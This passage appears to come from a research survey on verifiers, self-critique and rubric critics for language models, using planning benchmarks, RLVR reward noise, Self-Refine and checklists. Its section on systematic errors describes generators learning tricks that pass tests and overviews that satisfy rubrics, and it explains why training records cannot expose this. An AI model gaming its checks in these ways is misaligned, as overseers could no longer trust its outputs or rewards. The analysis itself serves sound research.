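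If a critic gives scores instead of verdicts, its user can change the ceiling by raising the pass mark, which lowers *F* but usually lowers *T* as well. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the limit depends on which outputs get the very highest scores. Resampling with a strict enough pass mark gives perfect accuracy if only correct outputs score that high, but a ceiling remains if some wrong outputs do too. Returning the best-scoring of *N* outputs leads to the same limit. Results from a few attempts can't predict this limit because they depend mainly on how the critic treats poor outputs, and two critics that reject the same obvious failures may rank the best outputs very differently.

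### Random errors, systematic errors and training

When the verdict is a reward in training, the difference between *T* and *F* matters more directly than their ratio. A correct output earns an average reward of *T*, and a wrong one earns *F*. The standard RLVR procedure compares each output with the average reward for a group of outputs to the same problem, which is about *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Subtracting that average leaves

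- (1 − *p*)(*T* − *F*) for a correct output, and
- −*p*(*T* − *F*) for a wrong one.

If a check accepts correct outputs at rate *T* and incorrect ones at rate *F*, the difference *J* = *T* − *F* is known as Youden's index. A perfect check has *J* = 1. Random errors scale the training signal by *J*, which weakens it but doesn't change its direction as long as *J* is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents an idealised model in which accuracy climbs towards 100% when *J* is positive, drifts when *J* is zero and collapses when *J* is negative. While *J* stays positive, noise therefore changes only how fast the generator learns. The model requires the generator to succeed occasionally, since training can't reinforce a correct output that never appears.

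On hard tasks, the test suite gives a stronger training signal than the hypothetical critic, even though their *J* values are close (0.78 and 0.7). The standard procedure divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which false positives increase on these tasks. At *p* = 0.05, the gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers after this division is 3.3 for the tests and 1.7 for the critic.

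All of this assumes that errors depend only on whether an output is correct, so that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A generator may learn to produce outputs with that property.

Suppose 1% of wrong programs contain a trick that makes them always pass the tests, and the other 99% pass 1% of the time. *F* is still about 0.02, and *J* is still 0.78. But a program with the trick earns an average reward of 1, a correct program earns 0.8, and any other wrong program earns 0.01. Training therefore favours the trick over correct programs. As the trick spreads, *F* approaches 1 and *J* falls to −0.2. Someone who measured *J* before training would have expected steady improvement.

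Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. Let *a* be the share of outputs that the check accepts and *h* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so that the correct share of all outputs is *a*(1 − *h*). Growth in *a* adds correct outputs at a rate of (1 − *h*) times the growth of *a*, while growth in *h* removes them at a rate of *a* times the growth of *h*. Correctness falls when the second rate is larger than the first. For example, if *a* rises from 50% to 60% while *h* rises from 10% to 30%, the reward rises but the correct share falls from 45% to 42%.

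Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't reveal whether the check accepted wrong outputs. If the check returns the same verdicts in two cases, the generator receives the same rewards and the records are identical, even if all the accepted outputs were correct in one case and some were wrong in the other. No monitor that uses only the record can distinguish the two cases, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct outputs. The proof assumes that the record holds no information about correctness beyond the check's verdicts. A person can supply that information by reading some of the accepted outputs, and they show that such audits make a targeted correction possible.

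### Is verifying easier than generating?

People who expect critics to have a high *T* and a low *F* often argue that verifying an answer is easier than producing one. If a question has exactly one correct answer, verifying is no harder, because anyone who can find the answer can compare it with a proposed one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this reasoning fails when there are many correct answers, because a generator needs to find only one and can choose an easy one, while a verifier must judge whatever it receives. Programming is an extreme case. Many students can write a program that sorts a list, but by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists.

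The benefit of a critic also varies by task. Lu and colleagues measured it as *A* − *p*, the improvement from unlimited resampling, and found it was larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for factual questions. A filled Sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, but a critic that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it from the proposed answer. Matrix multiplication showed no such advantage either, although it is pure calculation.

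Results on harder mathematics give the claim some support. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models of 2025 had written to olympiad-level problems. Models consistently verified solutions correctly more often than they solved the problems. That comparison makes verification look easier than it is, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck and a proof almost never is. Weaker critics marked nearly every step as correct. Accepting every step would have given 58% accuracy, since 58% of the steps were correct.

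Verification becomes easier when the critic has a narrower question to answer. To check a diagnosis from a scan, a critic has to read the scan again, which is most of the original task. *Verification Mirage* tests a narrower check. When a model's fresh answer disagrees with one it had accepted, the method turns the disagreement into a question about a single visible detail, which the model answers without seeing either diagnosis. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The ratio of *T* to *F* improved, but most of the wrong answers still got through.

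### When to accept, reject or ask a person

What to do with a verdict depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *r* be the probability that an output is correct, given the verdict. For an accepted output, *r* is *A*. Let *L* be the cost of accepting a wrong output, *M* the cost of rejecting a correct one and *H* the cost of having a person decide, assuming for now that the person is always right. The expected costs are:

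- (1 − *r*)*L* to accept,
- *rM* to reject,
- *H* to ask a person.

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. If *H* is below *LM*/(*L* + *M*), this means accepting the output when *r* is at least 1 − *H*/*L*, rejecting it when *r* is at most *H*/*M*, and asking a person in between. If *H* is above that threshold, asking a person is never worthwhile, and the output should be accepted only when *r* is above *L*/(*L* + *M*).

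Suppose *L* = 100, *M* = 10 and *H* = 5. The developer should then accept a program that is at least 95% likely to be correct, reject one that is at most 50% likely to be correct, and otherwise ask a person to check it. On the task with *p* = 0.5, a program that passes the invented test suite is correct 98% of the time, so the developer can accept it. A program that only the critic has approved is correct 82% of the time, so a person should check it. On the harder task, a program that passes the tests is correct 68% of the time, so a person should check it, and one that only the critic has approved is correct 19% of the time, so the developer should reject it.

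A rejected output can also be worth reviewing. Its chance of being correct is *p*(1 − *T*) / (*p*(1 − *T*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)). If the generator succeeds 95% of the time, a program that fails the invented tests is still correct with probability 0.79, because so few programs are wrong, and under the same costs a person should review it.

The rule also shows when to stop resampling. Stroebl and colleagues count a correct solution as a gain of 1 and no solution as 0. If a wrong solution counts as a loss of 4, accepting a solution is worthwhile only when *r* is above 80%. In their model of Llama 3.1 8B, *r* is 84% for the first attempt but not above 80% for the second, so it is better to stop after one attempt. If the loss is 10, *r* must be above 91%. The first attempt falls short of that, so it is better not to use the model at all.

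People also make mistakes, and *H* should include their expected cost. Estimating *F* is harder in practice and requires trusted labels for a sample of wrong outputs. If the true *F* is 0.02, a sample of 100 wrong outputs has a 13% chance of including none that pass the check. The estimates would then be *F* = 0 and *A* = 100%, even for the task where a third of accepted programs are wrong.

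## Planning and puzzles: self-critique against a sound verifier

A program can fully check plans and the answers to some puzzles, so researchers can measure exactly how accurate a critic is on these tasks. They can also replace the critic with the program in the same system to compare how much each one helps. In 2023, GPT-4 judged its own plans badly. Models from October 2024 nearly matched the program on several tests, but only when the prompt made them work through each action in turn.

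### A plan, checked and revised

In Blocksworld, the robot arm can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it is holding, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. Each of these four actions has preconditions. To pick up a block, for example, the arm must be empty, the block must be on the table, and nothing may be on top of it. Researchers usually write such rules in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and check plans with a validator called VAL.

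*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes a full run in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro checks its own plans. The problem starts with blocks D, A, B and E stacked from bottom to top and C alone on the table (letters replace the paper's block numbers here). The goal is to have A on D, B on E and C on B. A can stay where it is, and six actions are enough: unstack E and put it down, unstack B and stack it on E, then pick up C and stack it on B.

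The model's first plan put B on the table, C on B and E on C, and then picked up B even though C and E were on top of it. When prompted to check this plan, the model listed the preconditions of each action and stopped at the ninth action because B was covered. Its second plan unstacked C while E was still on top of it. The third reached the goal after six actions but then picked up A, which breaks the rules because A was on D and not on the table. The model finally accepted a valid plan, although it unnecessarily unstacks A from D and puts it straight back.

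All these verdicts were right, but one explanation was wrong. In criticising the first plan, the model wrote that B was not on the table, when it was. An error like this does no harm if the system uses only the verdict, but it can mislead the generator if the system includes the explanation in the next prompt.

This loop of proposing, checking and revising ends when the check accepts a plan or after a fixed number of rounds. Replacing only the model's own check with VAL shows how much the critic's mistakes reduce performance.

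### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, compared self-critique with a sound verifier, VAL, on 100 Blocksworld problems, with GPT-4 as the generator and a limit of 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 when it criticised its own plans, and 88 when VAL checked them. In the self-critique runs, GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

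Those 38 acceptances give a false positive rate of 84%, which overstates how often the critic accepts bad plans because it counts only final plans. The loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan, so nearly all final plans are ones it accepted, and the bad plans it rejected in earlier rounds are left out. The runs averaged 3.48 rounds, so GPT-4 judged about 348 plans in all and accepted only 92. For someone using the system, the more relevant figure is that 41% of the accepted plans were wrong.

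Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, had GPT-4 judge larger sets of solutions, including 500 Blocksworld plans, and found a much lower rate of 19%. They also tested the Game of 24, graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the names (in one version, "stack" becomes "overcome" and "on" becomes "craves"). The last two columns below show success rates on 100 problems per task.

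| Task | Correct solutions accepted (*T*) | Wrong solutions accepted (*F*) | One attempt | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% | 40% | 55% |
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% | 16% | 2% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-4 was slightly more likely to accept a wrong graph colouring than a correct one, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. They still matched the exact program's verdicts 72% of the time, because most of the colourings were wrong and GPT-4 rejected nearly everything. Rejecting every colouring would have matched 76% of the time. When the system relied on GPT-4's verdicts to decide whether to keep revising, it discarded correct colourings and usually ran out of rounds with a worse one.

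The Blocksworld result was better, but it also shows how errors build up over several rounds. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, 75% of accepted plans would be correct at the acceptance rates in the table. In the 2023 runs, only 59% were. One likely reason is that the problems that reach later rounds are mostly hard ones, an effect Stroebl and colleagues modelled for resampling.

### Self-correction without a list of rules

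Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested questions that have an answer key but no list of permitted moves. A model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Several wrong options on the common-sense questions look relevant, so a prompt to look for faults may lead the model to switch even when its first choice was right.

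Earlier papers had reported that self-correction helped on some of the same questions. Huang and colleagues attributed the difference to the design of those experiments. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model couldn't change a correct answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues also used the answer key this way, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%, but the method isn't useful in practice because it requires already having the answers.

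Another experiment, on a constrained writing task, included information in the criticism prompt that was missing from the original instructions. Its published scores rose from 44.0 to 67.0 with self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also compares debate with voting, using the same number of responses for each. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K after producing nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. A single attempt scored 76.7%, so debate improved accuracy, but by less than voting did.

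### How much the feedback matters

A sound verifier can report only that a plan is wrong, or it can also identify the first error. Alternatively, the system can give the generator no feedback and resend the original prompt until a solution passes the verifier. Stechly and colleagues tested all three approaches with GPT-4, allowing 15 rounds for the versions with feedback.

| Task | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
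|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback adds little. Their figures support this for three of the four tasks. But in Blocksworld, the model solved 27 more problems when the feedback named the first error than when it said only "wrong", and 15 more than when it made 25 fresh attempts at each problem. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction in 2023, 86% against 74% on 50 problems. Feedback that names a broken precondition often points to a specific repair, such as moving the block on top out of the way first. Listing every error instead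 of just the first did not help more.

Even in Blocksworld, where the best feedback gained 47 percentage points, 25 fresh attempts gained 32. Fresh attempts also take little compute, since the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. But more attempts would have helped little without the verifier. Taking the most common of 15 plans solved only 42% of the Blocksworld problems.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues drew on findings like these for LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a set of critics checks each plan the model proposes. The hard critics, which check correctness, are in practice executable verifiers such as VAL, test suites or simulators, while a language model may serve as a soft critic. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a single prompt for the next attempt. Once every hard critic accepts a plan, the system can return it.

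In the design, language models also convert each plan into the format a given verifier needs and help experts write down the rules of a new domain. People approve those rules once per domain and fill in missing details of the user's request once per problem, but they don't take part in the loop itself because that would require too much of their time.

With VAL as the hard critic and up to 15 rounds, the system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, because the model seldom proposed a valid plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on everyday scheduling with a limit of ten rounds. GPT-4o improved from 56% to 83% at finding meeting times that suited everyone's calendar, and from 3% to 40%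 at planning trips through several cities. On the longest trips, with ten cities, it went from solving none of 200 problems to solving six.

For these scheduling tasks, the verifiers were the same programs that scored the final answers. An accepted schedule was therefore correct by definition, but only under the rules in those programs. If no rule covers a traveller's dislike of early flights, the system may book one. A soft critic might help here, but these experiments measured only hard critics.

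### Self-critique with the rules and a procedure

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, returned to pure self-critique with models from October 2024. They gave the generator 16 solved examples and up to ten rounds to revise a plan. The critic's prompt contained the rules of the domain and instructions to find each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. On two of the tests, they also took a majority vote over five separate critiques of each plan.

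The table gives their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column is the gain from self-critique as a share of the gain from VAL. In Mini-Grid, a robot has to find keys and move through rooms.

| Test | No critique | Self-critique | VAL in the loop | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks (with voting) | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (with voting) | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% | all |
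| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Self-critique improved every result, and on the easier tests it did nearly as well as VAL. Voting accounted for only a small part of the improvement, since a single critique per round reached 85.5% on the first test. On the harder versions, self-critique achieved less of the possible gain. A longer plan gives the critic more chances to miss a broken precondition, and most of its errors in Blocksworld were false positives.

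On Mystery Blocksworld, the half-point difference between self-critique and VAL is well within the margin of error. A better critic could not have helped, because the generator failed to find a valid plan for 63% of the problems even with perfect checking. On the hard Mini-Grid problems, both the critic and the generator fell short. Self-critique scored 9 points lower than VAL, and the loop with VAL still left nearly half the problems unsolved.

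Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's prompt, one after another, and measured accuracy on 1,000 problems with 3–7 blocks.

| What the critic's prompt contained | First plan | After ten rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure, instruction to verify every action | 55.7% | 79.5% | 23.8 |
| Procedure and instruction, no rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 18.4 |
| Instruction to verify every action only | 55.2% | 64.0% | 8.8 |
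| General request to reason about the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% | 1.4 |

The general request produced almost no gain. The loops ended much sooner, after 3,400 model calls in total instead of 6,100, apparently because the critic accepted many bad plans immediately. Leaving out the rules lowered performance by only about 5 points. But Blocksworld is a well-known test, and the model had probably learned its rules in training. Leaving out the rules of an unfamiliar domain could lower performance more.

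### Why the results disagree

In the 2023 experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the domain along with each plan, so missing rules don't explain the older critics' results, at least in that experiment. But they left the form of the criticism open and provided no worked examples of checking.

The gain from self-critique depended heavily on the prompts, ranging from about 1 to 36 percentage points for the same model. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on problems with 3–5 blocks. With prompts from Stechly and colleagues, self-critique raised accuracy from 18.5% to 19.2% when the problem was in ordinary English, and from 39.2% to 65.0% when it was in PDDL and the prompt asked for written reasoning. With Bohnet and colleagues' own prompts and no voting, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. The comparisons also differed in how the generator received the problem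 and how many solved examples it saw, so the variation can't all be attributed to the critic's instructions.

Results also depend on the model. With the new prompts, GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve in Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues didn't try their prompts on the original GPT-4, so we can't tell from these results how much of its failure was due to the model and how much to the prompts.

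A later experiment found no benefit from self-critique even with GPT-4o. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), a model chose one action at a time, and the attempt ended if an action's preconditions were not met. A second call to the same model reviewed each action before it was executed. GPT-4o solved 40% of the 40 solvable tasks without this critic and 35% with it. Across four models, two-thirds of attempts ended in an unmet precondition, with or without the critic. The critic could not query the current state and had only the same history as the model it was checking. Each rejection also used up part of a limited budget, so 15% of attempts ran out of moves, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

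The experiment had only 40 tasks, too few to detect a modest benefit. None of the four models was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest using a sound validator to intercept bad actions instead, but did not test whether the agents would then recover.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have made the original tests too easy to be of much use for studying criticism. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with 3–5 blocks in one attempt. It solved 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld, where earlier models had solved a few per cent at most.

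A sound verifier still helped greatly on harder problems. On 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved 24% alone and 98% within seven rounds of feedback from a verifier. Its success rate rose from 64% to 94% at colouring graphs with 20 points, and from 13% to 44% in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The verifier itself cost almost nothing to run, but the extra attempts raised the cost of the Blocksworld problems from $52 to $139. A cheap model with a verifier can also beat a more expensive model working alone. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with up to 50 rounds of checking, for $2.48, while the reasoning model o1-mini reached 94% alone, for $2.70.

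Language models' planning ability has since improved much further. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 in up to 30 minutes per problem. When all names were replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It often recognised Blocksworld anyway, so some of that success may come from familiarity, but it did almost as well in four domains that it never identified.

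These models seem to do much of their checking before they give an answer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning that the model simulates actions as it plans. The 2024 critic needed detailed instructions to simulate actions. Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of a series of problems with 4 to 220 goal blocks. It failed often only on very large problems, where the specialised planners had already failed.

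Evidence from mathematics also suggests that reasoning models notice errors as they work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let each model begin a solution, planted an error in it, and had the model continue as if it had written the error. On GSM8K, the planted error reduced accuracy from 96% to 89% for R1, a reasoning model, and from 96% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. Huang and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't extend to everything that newer models do. But planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, because they are often steps it would have been unlikely to write.

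The two recent planning studies measured only the plans, so they don't show whether a separate round of self-critique would still help. It could add little on small problems. On the 115 problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, VAL could at least be relied on to reject every invalid plan. A model critic's score on past problems can't guarantee that it would do the same.

### When no plan exists

A plan validator can check a plan, but not the claim that a problem has no solution. If a goal requires A to be on B and B to be on A, the validator will reject every plan until the loop runs out of rounds. The loop never returns a wrong plan, but the user doesn't learn whether the problem is impossible or merely difficult, and would need a proof or an exhaustive search to find out.

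Language models have been poor at recognising impossible planning problems. Given 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, o1-preview correctly identified 27 and wrote a full, necessarily invalid plan for 54. On a version with random names, it also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised an impossible task in only 9% of attempts. They almost never declared a solvable task impossible, so they were usually right when they declared a task impossible.

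### What success with explicit rules can't establish

Bohnet and colleagues point out that planning differs from the reasoning tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments because the problem supplies the actions and their preconditions. A critic can therefore follow a fixed procedure, and in Bohnet and colleagues' ablation, most of the gain depended on stating that procedure explicitly. In effect, the prompt made the language model work through the checks that VAL runs automatically, with more computation and more mistakes.

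The high scores in Blocksworld and Logistics are therefore evidence that a capable model can apply rules it has been given, but much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can supply the rules. A critic judging whether the ward manager's note is considerate has no preconditions to look up and no resulting state to write out after each sentence. As Kambhampati objected, such tasks also lack the sound verifier that made it possible to measure the critic.

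## Self-critique where the rules are hard to write down

When a critic judges a covering note, a summary or a piece of advice, it has only a general standard to apply, such as "be considerate" or "leave out nothing important". Researchers have used self-critique on such tasks since 2022 and have often reported larger gains than in mathematics. It is harder to know how much of that gain is real, because there is no program to decide which outputs are better.

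### Early experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

One experiment tested whether critiques help people check summaries. Writers produced summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. People who saw the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who worked alone. They also reported more faults overall. The writers judged 71% of their reports valid, compared with 73% of the reports from people working alone, so the critiques did not simply lead people to accept invented faults.

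The critiques were less clearly useful for revision. The model revised summaries better with a critique than without one only when it wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions with no critique and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain the flaws it recognises. They trained the same model to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw, and to write a critique naming the flaw. Larger models improved at both, but there was no clear sign that the critiques were catching up with the yes-or-no judgments. A model may therefore rate a summary as probably flawed and still fail to name the flaw. The rating is enough for filtering summaries, but a person or model that has to repair one needs the explanation.

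In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used self-critique to produce training data. They gave Anthropic's model requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as one asking how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. It repeated this with principles drawn at random from a list of roughly ten, and the final answers became training examples. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmfulness in reinforcement learning.

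Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than earlier models of similar helpfulness that had learned from human labels. But Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the ratings partly reflect that instruction. Writing a critique before the revision reduced harm more than revising directly. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc.

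*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to finished answers without any training. One model wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it up to four times. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | What the score measures | One attempt | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Preferred in a direct comparison | 25.4% | 74.6% |
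| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preferred in a direct comparison | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Inventing an acronym | Preferred in a direct comparison | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | Concepts covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a program | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

In mathematics, the critic usually failed to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

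Specific feedback helped more than general feedback, though not always by much. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs in one attempt, 24.8% when it revised without feedback, 26.0% when it received a general comment such as "improve the efficiency", and 27.5% when the feedback named the slow part and suggested a change. In reversing sentiment, specific rather than general feedback raised the score from 31.2% to 43.2%.

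### Why a poor critic is hard to notice

Kambhampati's objection about tasks without a sound verifier applies to these results. A critic's confident, plausible remarks about an essay look the same whether or not they are right. Kambhampati gives a similar warning about plans that nobody intends to carry out. A model's wedding plan can look complete because no one tries to follow it and discovers that two steps conflict.

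People can also hide a model's weakness at self-critique. Kambhampati compares them to the questioner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answer. If a manager keeps asking a model for new versions of a note until one seems right, the manager has done the judging, even if the model wrote a critique each time.

The results in *Self-Refine* fit his objection fairly well. The gain was almost zero in mathematics, where an answer key existed, and largest on tasks scored by preference. The concept-covering task is an apparent exception, since its score can be checked, but Huang and colleagues found that the gain on this writing task disappeared once the first prompt stated every requirement.

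Still, the objection is to the evidence and does not prove that critics fail on these tasks. It applies equally to inferring from GPT-4's poor results on graph colouring that a model cannot recognise a rude sentence. People can often tell which of two notes is kinder without being able to state a rule, so their judgments can serve as ground truth, though they are noisy and expensive to collect.

### Measuring a critic without a complete verifier

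Planting an error gives researchers a known answer in a task that otherwise has none. This is the cleanest test of whether a critic can find a particular kind of flaw, but it covers only the kinds that researchers choose to plant. A critic that catches every omitted fact might still miss a patronising tone. Real drafts also contain several weaknesses at once, including some that nobody thought to plant.

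A critic can also be tested by comparing its choices with human judgments of the same outputs. Bai and colleagues wrote pairs of replies, ranked each pair, and checked whether a model chose the reply they had ranked higher. Models soon agreed with them on well over 90% of the first 221 pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, many of them about subtle harms. A high rate of agreement may therefore mean only that most pairs were easy. Agreement also can't show that the people were right, and on a contested standard, a different group might have ranked the pairs the other way. Using expert judges reduces simple mistakes but doesn't settle disagreements about values.

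Blind preference tests compare final outputs produced with and without criticism, without telling the judge which is which. They measure more directly what users care about, but a judge can prefer an answer for the wrong reason, such as its length. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on scores from Skywork, a model that predicts human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, this raised the small model's win rate by 11.3 points, but by only 5.3 points after an adjustment for answer length.

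Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human judges in some comparisons. They report that its preferences correlated with human preferences at 82% for reversing the sentiment of reviews, 71% for conversation and 68% for acronyms. Where GPT-4 also generated and critiqued the outputs, any bias it had could have affected all three steps.

Finally, researchers can score the parts of an open-ended task that a program can check, such as whether a story contains a required word. These scores are reliable, but they cover the requirements that least need a critic. A critic that helps a generator include all 30 required concepts in a sentence may not improve the sentence's quality.

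### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as "how good is this answer?", with several narrower ones. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes the whole process, from writing the criteria to training on the scores.

A language model writes the criteria as a separate list of yes-or-no questions for each request. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The model also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. It can write the list from the request alone, or it can first read several answers of varying quality and list the ways an answer might fail. In a manual comparison on 50 requests, the second method produced the better list 56% of the time and the worse one 38%. Its questions were also more likely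 to test one thing at a time.

A critic then reads the answer and scores it from 0 to 100 on each question. Because these scores vary from run to run, the critic produces 25 for each question and the system takes their average. If question *i* has weight *wᵢ* and average score *sᵢ*, the score for the whole answer is

Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

A weighted average lets strengths make up for faults. Suppose a rubric for the ward manager's note has five equally weighted questions: whether it names every nurse, explains the changes, thanks people, sounds friendly and keeps private matters private. A charming note that reveals why Dev has only one night might score 100, 95, 90, 90 and 0, an average of 75. A stiff note that reveals nothing might score 100, 60, 60, 50 and 100, an average of 74. The note that embarrasses Dev would rank higher, even though the critic scored every question correctly. If privacy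 is essential, failing that question should rule a note out whatever its average.

A critic can also give a flawed answer a perfect score if the rubric omits something. In early training runs, some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, because an overview could satisfy the rubric's questions. In response, the researchers added a question to every rubric about whether the answer addresses the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

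### Rubrics as training rewards

The checklist experiment used these scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on requests that real users had sent to chatbots. The model wrote two answers to each request. A larger Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answer more likely. Training used only the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist question.

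The table compares this with training on two other rewards. FollowBench and InFoBench test how well a model follows instructions with many requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare its answers to general prompts with those of another model.

| Training reward | FollowBench, all requirements met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
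| Same critic, no checklist | 70.3% | 76.1% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| Skywork | 69.5% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Checklist | 75.3% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 36.2% |

The second and last rows are the most useful to compare because the same critic produced 25 scores per judgment in both. Breaking the request into questions turned a reward that slightly harmed the model into one that helped it. The checklist method also used some program checks, but a version without them still reached 73.8% on FollowBench. These experiments trained a small model with a much larger critic, so they don't show that a model can improve itself as much.

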